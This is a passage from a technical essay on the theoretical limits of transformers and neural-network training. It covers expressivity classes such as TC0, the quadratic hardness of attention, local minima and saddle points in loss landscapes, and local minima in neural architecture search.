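Mamba-2 multiplies its table by one number at each token, and the original Mamba multiplies each entry of its memory by a separate number. After many tokens, the memory is a sum of terms, each multiplied by a long product of ordinary numbers. Threshold circuits can compute such products in constant depth, so these state-space models are also in TC0, although Siems and colleagues note that such bounds depend on assumptions about precision and the order of evaluation. Plain linear attention only adds to its memory, so it is in TC0 too.

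Multiplying ordinary numbers also gives the same result in any order, so 0.5 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.5. Siems and colleagues cite a proof that, at finite precision, a single layer with this type of update can track only changes whose order doesn't matter. Such a layer could track a clock hand moving forwards and backwards, but not three cups changing places.

The delta rule avoids this limit because it mixes the rows of the table. Suppose the five rows stand for positions and hold the labels 1 to 5. To swap positions 1 and 2, the layer uses the unit-length key k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. The rule subtracts βk(kᵀS) from the old table S, and here kᵀS is (1 − 2)/√2, or −1/√2. With β = 2, the update subtracts −1 from the first row and 1 from the second, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) into (2, 1, 3, 4, 5). With β = 1, it produces (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4, 5), and no later step can separate the first two labels.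 The original rule keeps β at 1 or below. Siems and colleagues raise the maximum to 2, which lets the layer swap rows.

One token can also describe a larger reordering of five objects, which may take up to four swaps. A single layer that applies four of these updates per token can follow any sequence of such reorderings. The modified KDA of Siems and colleagues applies one update per token. They prove that three layers are enough, and that one layer is not enough if its memory is bounded and takes only finitely many states.

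These designs remain parallel, because a computer can combine the updates in pairs just as it can combine swaps. The depth then grows with the logarithm of the length instead of staying constant, but this modest increase lets the designs go beyond TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and the delta rule shows that a design can avoid them by giving up only a little parallelism. Older recurrent networks with a nonlinear update also avoid these limits, but they give up parallel training altogether.

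Escaping the limit hasn't yet made much difference on ordinary text. Siems and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Their modified KDA beat transformers but only matched standard KDA, even though it could handle reorderings of three and four objects over longer sequences than the other KDA versions they tested.

Attention is better than a state-space model at finding an earlier input by its content. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) proves that, on a prediction task that requires this, a state-space model needs exponentially more width than softmax attention to do as well, because it has to keep every candidate separate in its fixed memory. When the relevant input is a known distance back, the state-space model does as well as attention with less memory. A hybrid can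 have both strengths, so these theorems are a good reason to expect one to need fewer resources than either pure design.

### Why exact attention takes quadratic time

Other theorems concern computing time. The number of comparisons in full attention grows quadratically with input length. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm can in general produce the same output in much less than quadratic time.

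The proof goes through a search problem called orthogonal vectors. Given 1,000 lists of zeros and ones and another 1,000 such lists, is there a pair, one from each group, that never has a 1 in the same place? Checking every pair takes a million comparisons, and no known method is much faster when the lists are more than a few times log n long. Attention can solve this problem, as a simplified version of the argument shows:

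1. Multiply every list in the first group by −27.6 and use the results as queries. Use the second group as keys. A matching pair has a dot product of 0, and every other pair scores −27.6 or lower.
2. Add one dummy token whose key scores −13.8 with every query. Give the dummy the value 1 and every other token the value 0.
3. Run the attention layer. If a query has no match, the other 1,000 tokens together have a weight of at most 1,000 × e^(−27.6), about 10⁻⁹ before normalization, while the dummy has about 10⁻⁶. The dummy takes 99.9 percent of the total, and the output is 0.999.
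4. If a query has a match, the matching token has a weight of 1 before normalization. The output is at most about 0.000001.

An algorithm that computed attention in much less than quadratic time would also find matching pairs that quickly. Even a rough approximation would be enough, as long as its error stayed below one half on every possible input, because 0.999 and 0.000001 are so far apart.

The theorem originally relied on SETH, which turned out to be false in October 2026. Chukhin notes that the algorithms that refuted SETH are not known to speed up the search for orthogonal vectors, so theorists can still assume directly that this search is hard, which was the middle step of the argument. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, state the quadratic bound for attention on that basis, and it holds whenever the length of the queries and keys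 grows with the text, however slowly. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the same hardness from a different hypothesis about logical formulas.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing other results on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms leave intact because they save only a slowly growing factor in the exponent. That hypothesis is too coarse to support quadratic bounds, which depend on much finer differences in running time. Chukhin offers some evidence that needs no hypothesis by showing that constant-depth circuits of "and" and "or" gates can't do much better than checking every pair. This result doesn't carry over to transformers, because threshold gates are more powerful.

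Faster methods avoid the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. Huang and Chen found a method that is exact up to a tiny error and takes less than quadratic time when the length d of the queries and keys is fixed. For n tokens, the time grows roughly as n^(2 − 2/(k+1)), where k is d/2 rounded down. That is almost proportional to n for d = 2 or 3. A typical large model has 128 numbers per key, which makes the exponent 1.97. At a million tokens, this would reduce the time by a factor of about 1.5, but overhead that the formula omits would cancel the gain.

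There is another way around the limit if the scores stay small. The exponential e^s is then close to 1 + s + s²/2, and each term can be regrouped to turn attention into a running table. The table for the squared term has 128 × 128 = 16,384 rows instead of 128, and each further term needs a table 128 times larger than the last. The proof above depends on scores as large as 27.6, where such a short formula is very inaccurate.

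Practical designs mostly drop the guarantee. Sparse attention would fail on a text built so that its selector rates the important token as unimportant. Linear attention computes a different function. Neither contradicts the theorem, which covers the worst possible input, not typical text. For the sufficiency question, then, the quadratic bound gives the minimum computation needed for one operation, which the leading developers have already found ways to use less.

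### From theorems to general intelligence

These results show that transformers cannot reach general intelligence only if general intelligence requires solving some problem outside TC0 exactly, at every length and in one pass. No current system is limited to one pass. A model that writes notes can solve everything in P, and a model that can call programs can hand the work to an ordinary computer. To process a billion swaps stored in a file, it can write a program of about ten lines instead of a billion-step chain of thought.

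People aren't known to have abilities beyond P either. A person who glances at a list of a thousand swaps also can't name the final arrangement, but can work it out with pencil and paper. Merrill and Sabharwal list deciding whether a logical formula can be true among the problems beyond one pass. If P ≠ NP, neither people nor ordinary computers can do this efficiently for every formula, so a transformer's failure to do it doesn't show that it is less capable than people.

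One could still object that the program, not the network, is tracking the swaps. This objection narrows the system to the network alone, which makes the conclusion much weaker.

Under the one-pass bound, if each reasoning step depends on the one before and no parallel shortcut exists, the model has to write something down or wait for a tool, so longer chains take more time and context. Designers who want a network to reason without writing tokens are trying to avoid this extra time and context. The bound is also a reason to distrust a quick answer to a question that needs many dependent steps.

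The positive theorems deserve just as much caution. They show that some setting of the weights can imitate any polynomial-time program, but this is weak evidence for sufficiency because a 1980s home computer with enough storage can run the same programs. Being able to run a program for general intelligence does not mean having one. The proofs also use hand-chosen weights that never make a mistake. If a trained model gets each step of a chain right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a thousand steps without error only 37 percent of the time. The theorems do not establish whether training finds weights that reliable, or finds the right method at all.

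## Local minima in training: does gradient descent get stuck?

Gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero, even if the weights there are poor. Researchers worried about this for decades. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who wrote a famous critique of early neural networks, conjectured that the problem would become harder as the number of inputs grew. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) cites a 1992 proof that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. He says these concerns played a major role in shrinking the field.

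Networks with billions of weights now train reliably. Mathematicians have constructed examples of bad local minima, but large networks rarely end up in them. Long, nearly flat stretches of the loss surface cause more trouble, as do solutions that fit the training data but lack the ability the developers wanted.

### Minima, saddles, plateaus and basins

The loss landscape of a network is the loss as a function of all its weights, with the architecture held fixed. With two weights it resembles a map on which the loss is the height. The survey by Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, defines its main features, which in plain words are these:

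- At a global minimum, the loss is as low as it gets anywhere.
- At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A local minimum is bad if a lower loss exists elsewhere.
- At a saddle point, the slope is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as on a mountain pass.
- On a plateau, the loss hardly changes over a wide area.
- A basin is a low region that every path out of leaves uphill. A bad basin contains no global minimum.

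Where the slope is zero, curvature distinguishes these cases. The loss rises both ways along a direction of positive curvature and falls both ways along a direction of negative curvature.

### Two small examples

The simplest interesting network has two weights, a and b, in a chain. It multiplies the input, 1, by a and then by b, and the output should be 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². The slope of the loss is 2b(ab − 1) for a and 2a(ab − 1) for b. Both slopes are zero only when ab = 1 or when a and b are both 0. The loss is 0 wherever ab = 1, so all these points are global minima. When a and b are both 0, the loss is 1.

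The second case is a saddle. If a and b both rise from 0 to t, the loss becomes (t² − 1)², which is less than 1 for small t. If a rises to t and b drops to −t, it becomes (t² + 1)², which is more than 1. The curvatures per unit of distance in these two directions are −2 and +2. With small steps, gradient descent ends at the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line b = −a.

Gradient descent can still be slow near a saddle point. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has a saddle point at a = b = 0. Starting from a = b = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1, each early step multiplies both weights by only about 1.2. After 25 steps the loss is still 0.98, and someone watching might conclude that training had got stuck. After 45 steps it is below 0.001.

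The second example has bad local minima. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the step in feed-forward layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. One such unit with a weight w, an input of 1 and a target of 1 has the loss (max(0, w) − 1)². For positive w, the slope is 2(w − 1), and following it downhill leads to the global minimum at w = 1. For negative w, the output is 0, the loss is 1 and the slope is exactly 0. Every negative w is therefore a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there never moves. Too large a step from a positive w can also land there. For example, from w = 3 with a learning rate of 0.8, the next value is 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.2.

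Suppose m of these units work side by side and the network adds their outputs. With small steps, training fails only if all m weights start negative, because a single positive weight can bring the sum to 1. If the starting signs are random, the chance of failure is 2⁻ᵐ, which is one half for one unit, about one in a thousand for ten, and less than 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. The bad region still exists in a wider network, and the loss there is still 1, but the simplest reason width helps is that this region takes up a smaller share of the starting points.

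Whether bad local minima exist also depends on the activation function. For one unit followed by a second weight and trained on one example, Sun and colleagues show that bad local minima exist exactly when the activation function equals zero at one of its own peaks or troughs. ReLU meets this condition because it is flat at zero for all negative inputs, but leaky ReLU does not, since it multiplies negative inputs by a small factor such as 0.01.

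### Results for larger networks

A network with a million weights has a million curvatures at each point where the slope is zero, and the point is a local minimum only if none of them is negative. If each curvature were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, a network with just 100 weights would have about one minimum for every 10³⁰ saddle points. Curvatures are not independent, but physicists have reached a similar conclusion for random functions of many variables. They also found that points of zero slope have a larger share of negative curvatures when their loss is higher. In these functions, nearly all points of zero slope at high loss are saddle points, and local minima have almost the same loss as the global minimum.

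The loss of a neural network is not a random function, so Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction on networks trained to classify shrunken images, in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They found the flat points with Newton's method, which moves towards saddles as well as minima because it divides each slope by the curvature, including its sign. As predicted, the share of negative curvatures rose with the loss. Many curvatures were close to zero, so plateaus surrounded the saddles, and they argued that these plateaus give the illusion of a local minimum. The test covered only tiny networks with one hidden layer. Six years later, Sun and colleagues still considered it an open question whether saddles or local minima are the bigger problem.

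Kawaguchi proved a cleaner result for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activations such as ReLU. With squared loss, every local minimum is global, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle point. The proof requires only mild conditions on the data, such as no more outputs than inputs, and none on the depth or the layer widths. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to any convex, differentiable loss, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

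However, depth makes the saddles harder to escape. With three weights in a chain and the loss (abc − 1)², every curvature at the origin is zero. Starting from a = b = c = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights take about 5,000 steps to reach 0.1, compared with about 25 for a chain of two.

Linear networks can compute only linear functions, however deep they are. Kawaguchi extended his theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that whether a path through the network is active doesn't depend on the input. In a real ReLU network it does, and without that dependence the network would be linear. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about networks used in practice.

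Other proofs deal with very wide networks. Each training example has a vector of slopes that describes how the network's output for that example changes with each weight. With squared loss, the total slope is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the error on its example. If the vectors are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others, this sum is zero only when every error is zero, so training can stop only at a perfect fit. In the first small example, the single vector is (b, a), which is zero only at the saddle. In the second, the vector is zero for every negative w, which is why training stops there. A sufficiently wide network starts with independent vectors, and they stay independent because its weights need to move only slightly to fit the data.

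This argument needs at least as many weights as training examples, a condition language models are far from meeting. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, pretrained their models on at least 50 tokens of text per weight. Another theorem in the survey by Sun and colleagues has a similar requirement. It shows that a network has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. With one unit fewer, bad strict minima can exist. Even the widest networks can have flat bad local minima, which have a way out across a plateau. An older theorem had ruled these out, but its proof had a gap, and researchers later found a counterexample.

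### Counterexamples in networks of exactly the right size

The clearest evidence that gradient descent can get stuck comes from Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. One fixed network with k ReLU units generates the correct answers, and gradient descent trains a second network to match it. If the second network also has k units, a perfect solution certainly exists, because it could simply copy the first. The researchers ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes and counted the runs that ended in bad local minima:

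| Units in the target network | Trained network the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found | None found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | None found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | None found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | None found |

They also proved that these were true minima rather than saddle points where training had slowed. At each stopping point, a computer checked in exact arithmetic that the slope was tiny, that the loss curved clearly upward in every direction, and that the curvature couldn't change quickly nearby. Together these facts guarantee a local minimum within about a millionth of a unit of the point, and the loss there was too high for it to be a global minimum.

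These results contradict the simple claim that problems with many dimensions have no bad minima, since the failures became more common as the networks grew. The proof covers target networks of 6 to 20 units, and for nearly all random targets it holds for any number of inputs. But a little spare capacity removed the problem in these experiments. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) helps explain why by showing that adding one or two units turns whole families of these minima into saddles. Practical networks have far more capacity than any single task needs, which probably explains why they rarely get stuck in this way.

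### Low-loss paths between solutions

Two training runs that start from different random weights end at different solutions, and the loss usually rises along the straight line between them. In 2018, two research groups found that a curved path usually avoids this rise. Sun and colleagues describe how one group trained a 164-layer image classifier several times, then connected two of the solutions with a curve that had one adjustable point in the middle. The group used gradient descent to move that point to minimize the average loss along the curve. The loss stayed almost constant from one end to the other.

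The first small example shows how extra width makes this possible. With loss (ab − 1)², the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are cut off from each other, because any path between them crosses a = 0, where the loss is 1. Add a second pair of weights, so that the output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and let the second pair start at zero. The path now runs as follows:

1. Raise a₂ to 1. Since b₂ is 0, the output doesn't change.
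2. Lower b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising b₂ from 0 to 1. The output stays at 1.
3. Move a₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect because b₁ is now 0.
4. Lower b₁ from 0 to −1 and b₂ from 1 to 0 together. The output is still 1.
5. Return a₂ to 0.

The training loss stays at zero along the whole path between the solutions. This suggests that, in large networks, good solutions form connected regions instead of separate minima. Solutions along the path may not perform equally well on new data, because the path keeps only the training loss low.

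### Plateaus and jumps in transformers

Transformers often plateau for a long time in training, then improve suddenly. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains this for a task in which the next token depends only on the few tokens before it. Each text comes from a new random table of probabilities, so the model can't memorize the table and has to estimate it by counting within the text.

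In the text A C B A C B B C A C, a predictor that ignores context counts the tokens and gives C a probability of 40 percent and A and B 30 percent each. One that uses the last token counts what followed each earlier C, which was B twice and A once. One that uses the last two tokens counts what followed "A C", which was B both times. If the next token depends on the previous two, the third predictor is the best.

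A transformer with two attention layers can compute all three. For the best one, a head in the first layer copies the token one place back and another copies the token two places back. The second layer then finds earlier positions with the same history and averages the tokens that came next. Switching off the head that copies from two places back turns the network into the one-token predictor.

Varre and colleagues proved that the slope is almost zero at these simpler predictors. The slope for a weight is the average of the prediction error times the sensitivity of the prediction to that weight. With the second head off, the sensitivities depend only on the last token. Ignoring the token before it makes the predictions too high in some texts and too low in others, but these errors average to zero for each last token. This resembles the saddle of (ab − 1)² because the second head outputs nothing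 and the second-layer weights that would use its output are also zero, so changing either one alone has no effect.

The paper calls the points near-stationary because the slope reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long texts and infinitely large weights. The theorem doesn't determine how long training stays near one. In an experiment with 5 different tokens and texts of 32 tokens, both heads first spread their attention evenly, then settled on the previous token while the loss levelled off. Later, one head shifted to the token two places back and the loss dropped quickly, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that a transformer can't learn a skill.

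Proofs that training succeeds cover models much simpler than transformers. In *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, Choi, Wang and Huang (2026) studied a model without attention that predicts the next token from the current one alone. Each of the V tokens in its vocabulary has one vector for when it is the current token and another for when it is the next. If the vectors have at least a constant times √V entries and the true probabilities have a simple enough structure, gradient descent with a little added noise closes more than seven eighths of the gap between uniform guessing and the best possible predictions. The main step shows that, in the region training can reach, the loss has either a clear slope or a direction of negative curvature wherever predictions are poor. For comparison, the 2017 transformer had a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, which makes √V about 192, and vectors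 with 512 entries, but the theorem does not specify the constant.

Choi and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that a small transformer trained on sequences of two symbols can end in a local minimum, depending on the data and the starting weights. Transformers can therefore have bad local minima. In *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, Huan and Yuan (2026) note that their stability and convergence results depend on conditions beyond the architecture itself.

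### Measurements during pretraining

Zhou and colleagues tracked the largest curvatures of the loss landscape while pretraining language models with 93 million and 170 million weights. They also plotted the loss along a random direction through the current weights. The curvature was very high just after the first step and then fell steeply.

High curvature limits the learning rate, because steps become unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. The loss θ² from the first section has a curvature of 2, so its limit is 1, which is why a learning rate of 1.1 made the loss rise. When Zhou and colleagues raised the learning rate to its full value within only 16 steps, the loss spiked and then levelled off for a while. The step size causes this kind of plateau, not a local minimum, and developers avoid it by raising the learning rate more slowly.

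Later in training, the main influence is the noise from sampling text at each step, which larger samples, called batches, reduce. Training with 7.8 million tokens per step led to a deeper, narrower basin than training with 0.49 million. When the loss had nearly stopped falling, increasing the batch size made it fall again. Cutting the learning rate 16-fold had almost the same effect as making the batch 16 times larger. In another test, runs that increased the batch size at different times all ended up on the same loss curve.

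These results suggest that the stalled runs were not in bad local minima, since more accurate gradients would not get a model out of one. They also show that different runs consistently reach the same loss, at least at this small scale. But the researchers can't fully explain why the curves merge, and the measurements don't show how far the common curve is from the global minimum.

### How architecture changes what training finds

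Two networks can have exactly the same expressive power but differ in learnability, for example when only one has residual connections. In the earlier chain of three weights, now with a target of 2, the output without residual connections is abc, and the slope of the loss is zero when all three weights are zero. With residual connections, each layer adds its output to its input, so the output is (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c). At the same starting point, the output is already 1, the loss is 1, and the slope for each weight is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, two steps bring the loss below 0.01.

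Both chains can multiply their input by any number, so they can compute the same functions. The residual version only shifts the landscape, moving the saddle from (0, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, −1), far from the small weights where training usually starts. Sun and colleagues reproduce pictures of this effect in real networks. The loss along two random directions looks jagged around a trained 110-layer network without residual connections, but looks like a smooth bowl around a 121-layer network with similar shortcuts. Two directions out of millions show only a little of a landscape, but the networks with smooth pictures are the ones that train easily in practice.

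Parity is a much harder case. Each input is 50 random bits, and the label is whether a fixed, secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A small network can represent this function, because two layers of threshold gates can compute the parity of any chosen bits. Each example also gives a linear equation modulo 2 in 50 unknowns, which are whether each bit is in the subset, so a program that solves such equations can find the subset from only about 60 examples.

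Gradient descent would need vastly more. If the bits and the label are written as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the bits in the subset. The product of two different parities averages to zero over all inputs, so a network that had found 24 of 25 secret bits and computed their parity would be no more accurate than a coin flip, and its loss would not reflect how close it was.

The slope for any weight has one part that is the same for every secret subset and another that depends on the subset. The squares of the second part, summed over all 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, have a fixed total set by how sensitive the output is to the weight, so for a typical subset this part is only about 2⁻²⁵ of the sensitivity, or one part in 33 million. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the signal would take about 2⁵⁰ (10¹⁵) examples. The landscape is flat almost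 everywhere, although it has no trap.

Smaller subsets and intermediate steps make parity much easier to learn. If the secret subset has 3 bits, there are only 19,600 candidates, and the signal is about 1/140 of the sensitivity. If the training text also gives the running result after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Chain of thought therefore helps with learnability as well as expressive power, if the model has examples of good intermediate steps.

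*Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of how architecture guides training. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides a small grid of weights across the image, so each output depends only on a small patch and every patch shares the same weights. A fully connected layer gives each output its own weight for every pixel. For an image of 4 by 4 pixels and a grid of 3 by 3 weights, the convolution has 9 weights and 4 outputs. A fully connected layer with 4 outputs has 64 weights, and it computes the same thing if 28 of them are zero and the other 36 are four copies of the 9. Any convolutional network is therefore also a fully connected network with particular weights.

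The researchers trained a small convolutional network to sort photographs into ten classes, and it reached about 72 percent accuracy on new images. At various points during training, they converted a copy into the equivalent fully connected network and continued training it without the convolutional constraints. A fully connected network of the same size trained from scratch reached 55 to 58 percent. A network converted before any training reached about 62.5 percent, because its starting weights already had the convolutional pattern. Networks converted after about 20 passes through the data did slightly better than the original convolutional network.

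The rewritten networks also stayed close to where they started. Weights outside the small patches made up at most 8 percent of the total, measured by the length of the weight vector, compared with about 97 percent in the network trained from scratch. So the fully connected network could represent good solutions, but gradient descent didn't find them from an ordinary start. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) also concludes that these solutions lie in regions gradient descent can hardly reach. The experiments used small images and unusually simple training settings, though a larger network on a 100-class task gave similar results.

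D'Ascoli and colleagues point out that gradient descent can minimize the training loss with or without the convolutional constraints. Local minima in the usual sense therefore don't explain the gap. The networks differ in which low-loss solution they reach, and only some of those solutions work on new images.

### What "no bad local minima" would mean for general intelligence

If a network's loss landscape has no bad local minima, training can reach the network's best parameters, but those parameters may still be useless. The 2017 theorem on linear networks with any convex loss shows that a deep linear network has no bad local minima, even when the task is the parity of two bits. At its global minimum, however, the network outputs zero for every input, which is no better than ignoring the input.

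The risk of gradient descent getting stuck in a bad local minimum is a weak argument against transformers being enough for advanced AI. The known traps mostly disappear when the network has spare capacity. Loss also falls smoothly as compute grows, which would be surprising if training runs kept ending in minima of very different depths.

A low pretraining loss still doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 1. The average loss then falls by 0.000001, which no one would notice on a training curve. Two models with nearly the same loss could differ in whether they have the skill, just as the image networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues could all fit their training data and still differ on new photographs. Rare but important skills, such as recovering from an unusual mistake halfway through a long project, seem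 especially likely to differ between such models.

Reinforcement learning can target such skills directly, but it has plateaus too. If a model succeeds at a task once in a million attempts and developers sample 1,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1 percent. If none does, the model earns no reward and the slope is zero, as it is for a ReLU unit with a negative weight. Developers can start with easier versions of the task or reward partial progress, but those steps are difficult to design for open-ended work.

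Transformers might have the same limitation as the fully connected network in the convolution experiment. They may be able to compute a better way of processing text that training from an ordinary initialization doesn't find, and the loss curve would not show this. Researchers would have to build the missing structure into the architecture, and their chances of finding it depend on the landscape of architectures rather than that of weights.

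## Local minima among architectures: what automated search has found

Researchers mostly improve architectures by changing a design, training it and keeping the change if the loss falls. Like gradient descent, this process moves downhill in loss, but it searches over designs instead of weights.

The architecture landscape is a graph whose points are complete designs. A line joins any two designs that differ by one edit, such as a new connection or a different activation function. A point's height is the loss its design reaches after training with a fixed amount of data and compute. A design is at a local minimum if every design one edit away has a higher loss, but some design further away has a lower one.

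### An example with three choices

Take a transformer and three possible changes. Change T replaces the softmax with the running table of linear attention. Change E adds a component that erases old entries from the table, and change K makes the keys longer so that entries overlap less. Every design gets the same compute, so a component that does nothing useful raises the loss by taking compute from the rest. The losses here are invented:

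| Changes made | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| E | 3.04 |
| K | 3.06 |
| T | 3.10 |
| T and E | 3.05 |
| T and K | 3.08 |
| E and K | 3.10 |
| T, E and K | 2.90 |

Each of the three changes makes the original transformer worse on its own. The original has no table for the eraser to erase, its softmax doesn't need longer keys, and the table mixes up its entries without the other two changes. Together, the changes lower the loss by 3 percent, which by the simple scaling law is about as much as doubling the compute would. Testing them one at a time would miss this improvement.

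Such a researcher is hill climbing, which means training every neighbour, moving to the best one, and stopping when no neighbour is better. Hill climbing ends at 3.00 if it starts from the original or from any design with one change, and at 2.90 if it starts from any of the other four. A minimum's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, so each basin here contains four designs.

Testing pairs of changes doesn't reveal the better design either, since every pair is worse than the original. But a researcher who kept T and E anyway would be one edit away from 2.90. Trying all eight designs is easy when there are three choices, but with 30 choices there are 30 single edits, 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

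Noise adds false minima. Two training runs of the same design end at different losses because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose that each of the three changes lowered the loss by 0.02 regardless of the others, so that the landscape had only one minimum. If losses varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and two designs one change apart were each trained once, the worse design would have the lower loss 24 percent of the time. The original might reach 2.97 by chance while its three neighbours reached 2.98, 2.99 and 3.01, and hill climbing would stop there. Averaging three runs of each design would reduce the error rate to 11 percent.

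### Hill climbing on benchmark tables

Neural architecture search automates this process. A program picks designs from a search space that people have specified, trains them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Because training thousands of networks takes a lot of computing time, several research groups trained every design in a small search space and recorded the accuracies in benchmark tables, so that a search program only has to look them up.

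White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, used three of these benchmarks. All of them cover image classifiers made by stacking copies of a small module called a cell:

- NASBench-101 has about 423,000 cells, which differ in how up to five operations connect and in whether each one is a small convolution, a larger one or a pooling step.
- In NASBench-201, a cell has six connections with five options each, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 designs.
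- NASBench-301 covers about 10¹⁸ designs. Nobody could train that many, so a set of statistical models predicts the accuracy of each.

They compared hill climbing with random search and three more elaborate methods. Regularized evolution mutates good designs and discards old ones. Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next design, and BANANAS, an earlier method of White's, uses a neural network to do this. Each method could evaluate 300 designs per trial, and the researchers averaged the results of 200 trials. If hill climbing got stuck before reaching 300, it continued from another design.

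The researchers ran each experiment twice, once with the usual noise and once with less. They reduced the noise by averaging the three recorded training runs of each design in NASBench-101 and NASBench-201, and the predictions of all the models in NASBench-301. With less noise, hill climbing, which takes only five lines of code, beat every other method on NASBench-101 and NASBench-301. With the usual noise, it performed about as well as Bayesian optimization. On one of the three image datasets in NASBench-201, every method did worse after averaging, which the researchers attributed to very high noise in the original data.

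NASBench-201 is small enough to start hill climbing from every design, so they could also count the minima for one image collection:

| Height of each design | Local minima | Starts that reach the best design | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 47.4% | 5.36 |
| One run | 55 | 6.71% | 4.97 |
| A random number | 616 | 0.717% | 2.56 |

The last row is a baseline with random heights, and simple arithmetic predicts its number of local minima. Each design has 24 neighbours, because each of the six connections has four alternatives. With random heights, a design has a 1 in 25 chance of being lower than all its neighbours, so about 625 of the 15,625 designs should be local minima. The real landscape has about 30 times fewer, because similar designs tend to perform similarly. Using one run per design instead of the average of three more than doubles the number of minima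 and shrinks the basin of the best design from almost half of all starting points to a fifteenth. Some of the 21 minima found with three runs are probably also due to noise, since averaging three runs doesn't remove all of it.

Huang and Li (2023), in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, reached a similar conclusion about NASBench-101. They mapped more than 1,500 landscapes of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, and found most of them smooth, with close to a single minimum. The NASBench-101 landscape was rougher, with 5,908 local optima among about 359,000 designs. Even so, half of all random starts led, in about three steps on average, to an optimum with an accuracy above 94.3 percent, better than 98.58 percent of all designs.

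That figure is weak evidence that the landscape is easy to descend, because a random sample of 49 designs also has an even chance of including one from the top 1.42 percent. Hill climbing needs at least that many training runs, since it trains every neighbour of the current cell at each step and a typical cell has about 20. The comparison by White and colleagues is better evidence, because hill climbing beat random search with equal budgets.

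Huang and Li also tested how easily a search can leave an optimum by making two random edits to it and then climbing again. From most optima, this led to a different optimum more than half the time, but from the good ones it rarely led to a better one. A search therefore reaches a good design quickly and then has trouble finding the best, as we would expect if the transformer is good but not optimal.

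### From image cells to transformers

None of these benchmarks contains a transformer. Huang and Li explicitly leave transformers out of their conclusions because including them would require too much computation. The benchmark designers also fixed everything outside the cell and allowed only a few operations inside it, all already known to work. A space like that is unlikely to contain a very poor local minimum.

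Distance is a bigger problem for the comparison. White and colleagues measured how accuracy changes along random walks through NASBench-201. Designs one edit apart have similar accuracy, but the correlation almost disappears beyond about 3.5 edits, out of a maximum of six. If language models behave the same way, the performance of designs near the transformer is a poor guide to the performance of designs many edits away.

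The distance between the transformer and a rival architecture depends on which edits are permitted. If replacing an attention layer with a Mamba layer counts as one edit, a state-space model is a close neighbour of the transformer. If an edit can change only one multiplication or one connection, the same model is dozens of edits away. Calling the transformer a local minimum therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the permitted edits.

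Cost also changes how people search. A program can look up 300 image classifiers in a table, but no company can train 300 full-size language models to compare them, so researchers test small models or stop training early. Stopping early would reject a design that starts slowly but ends up best. Huang and Li measured how much early stopping distorts the NASBench-101 landscape. After 12 of the 108 passes through the data, the correlation between the early and final rankings of designs was 0.66. After four passes it was 0.50, and of the designs in the top tenth of either ranking, only 16 percent were in the top tenth of both.

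### Searches that started from a transformer

Google researchers ran the best-known early searches, and both produced modified transformers. In 2019, David So and colleagues used an evolutionary search to improve the translation transformer. The resulting Evolved Transformer added convolutions to some layers. Their 2021 search, Primer, could change the network's program at a much lower level. Its two most important changes were squaring the output of the ReLU and adding a small convolution after the computation of queries, keys and values. The researchers reported that Primer needed about a quarter of the compute to match the original transformer in one language-modelling test.

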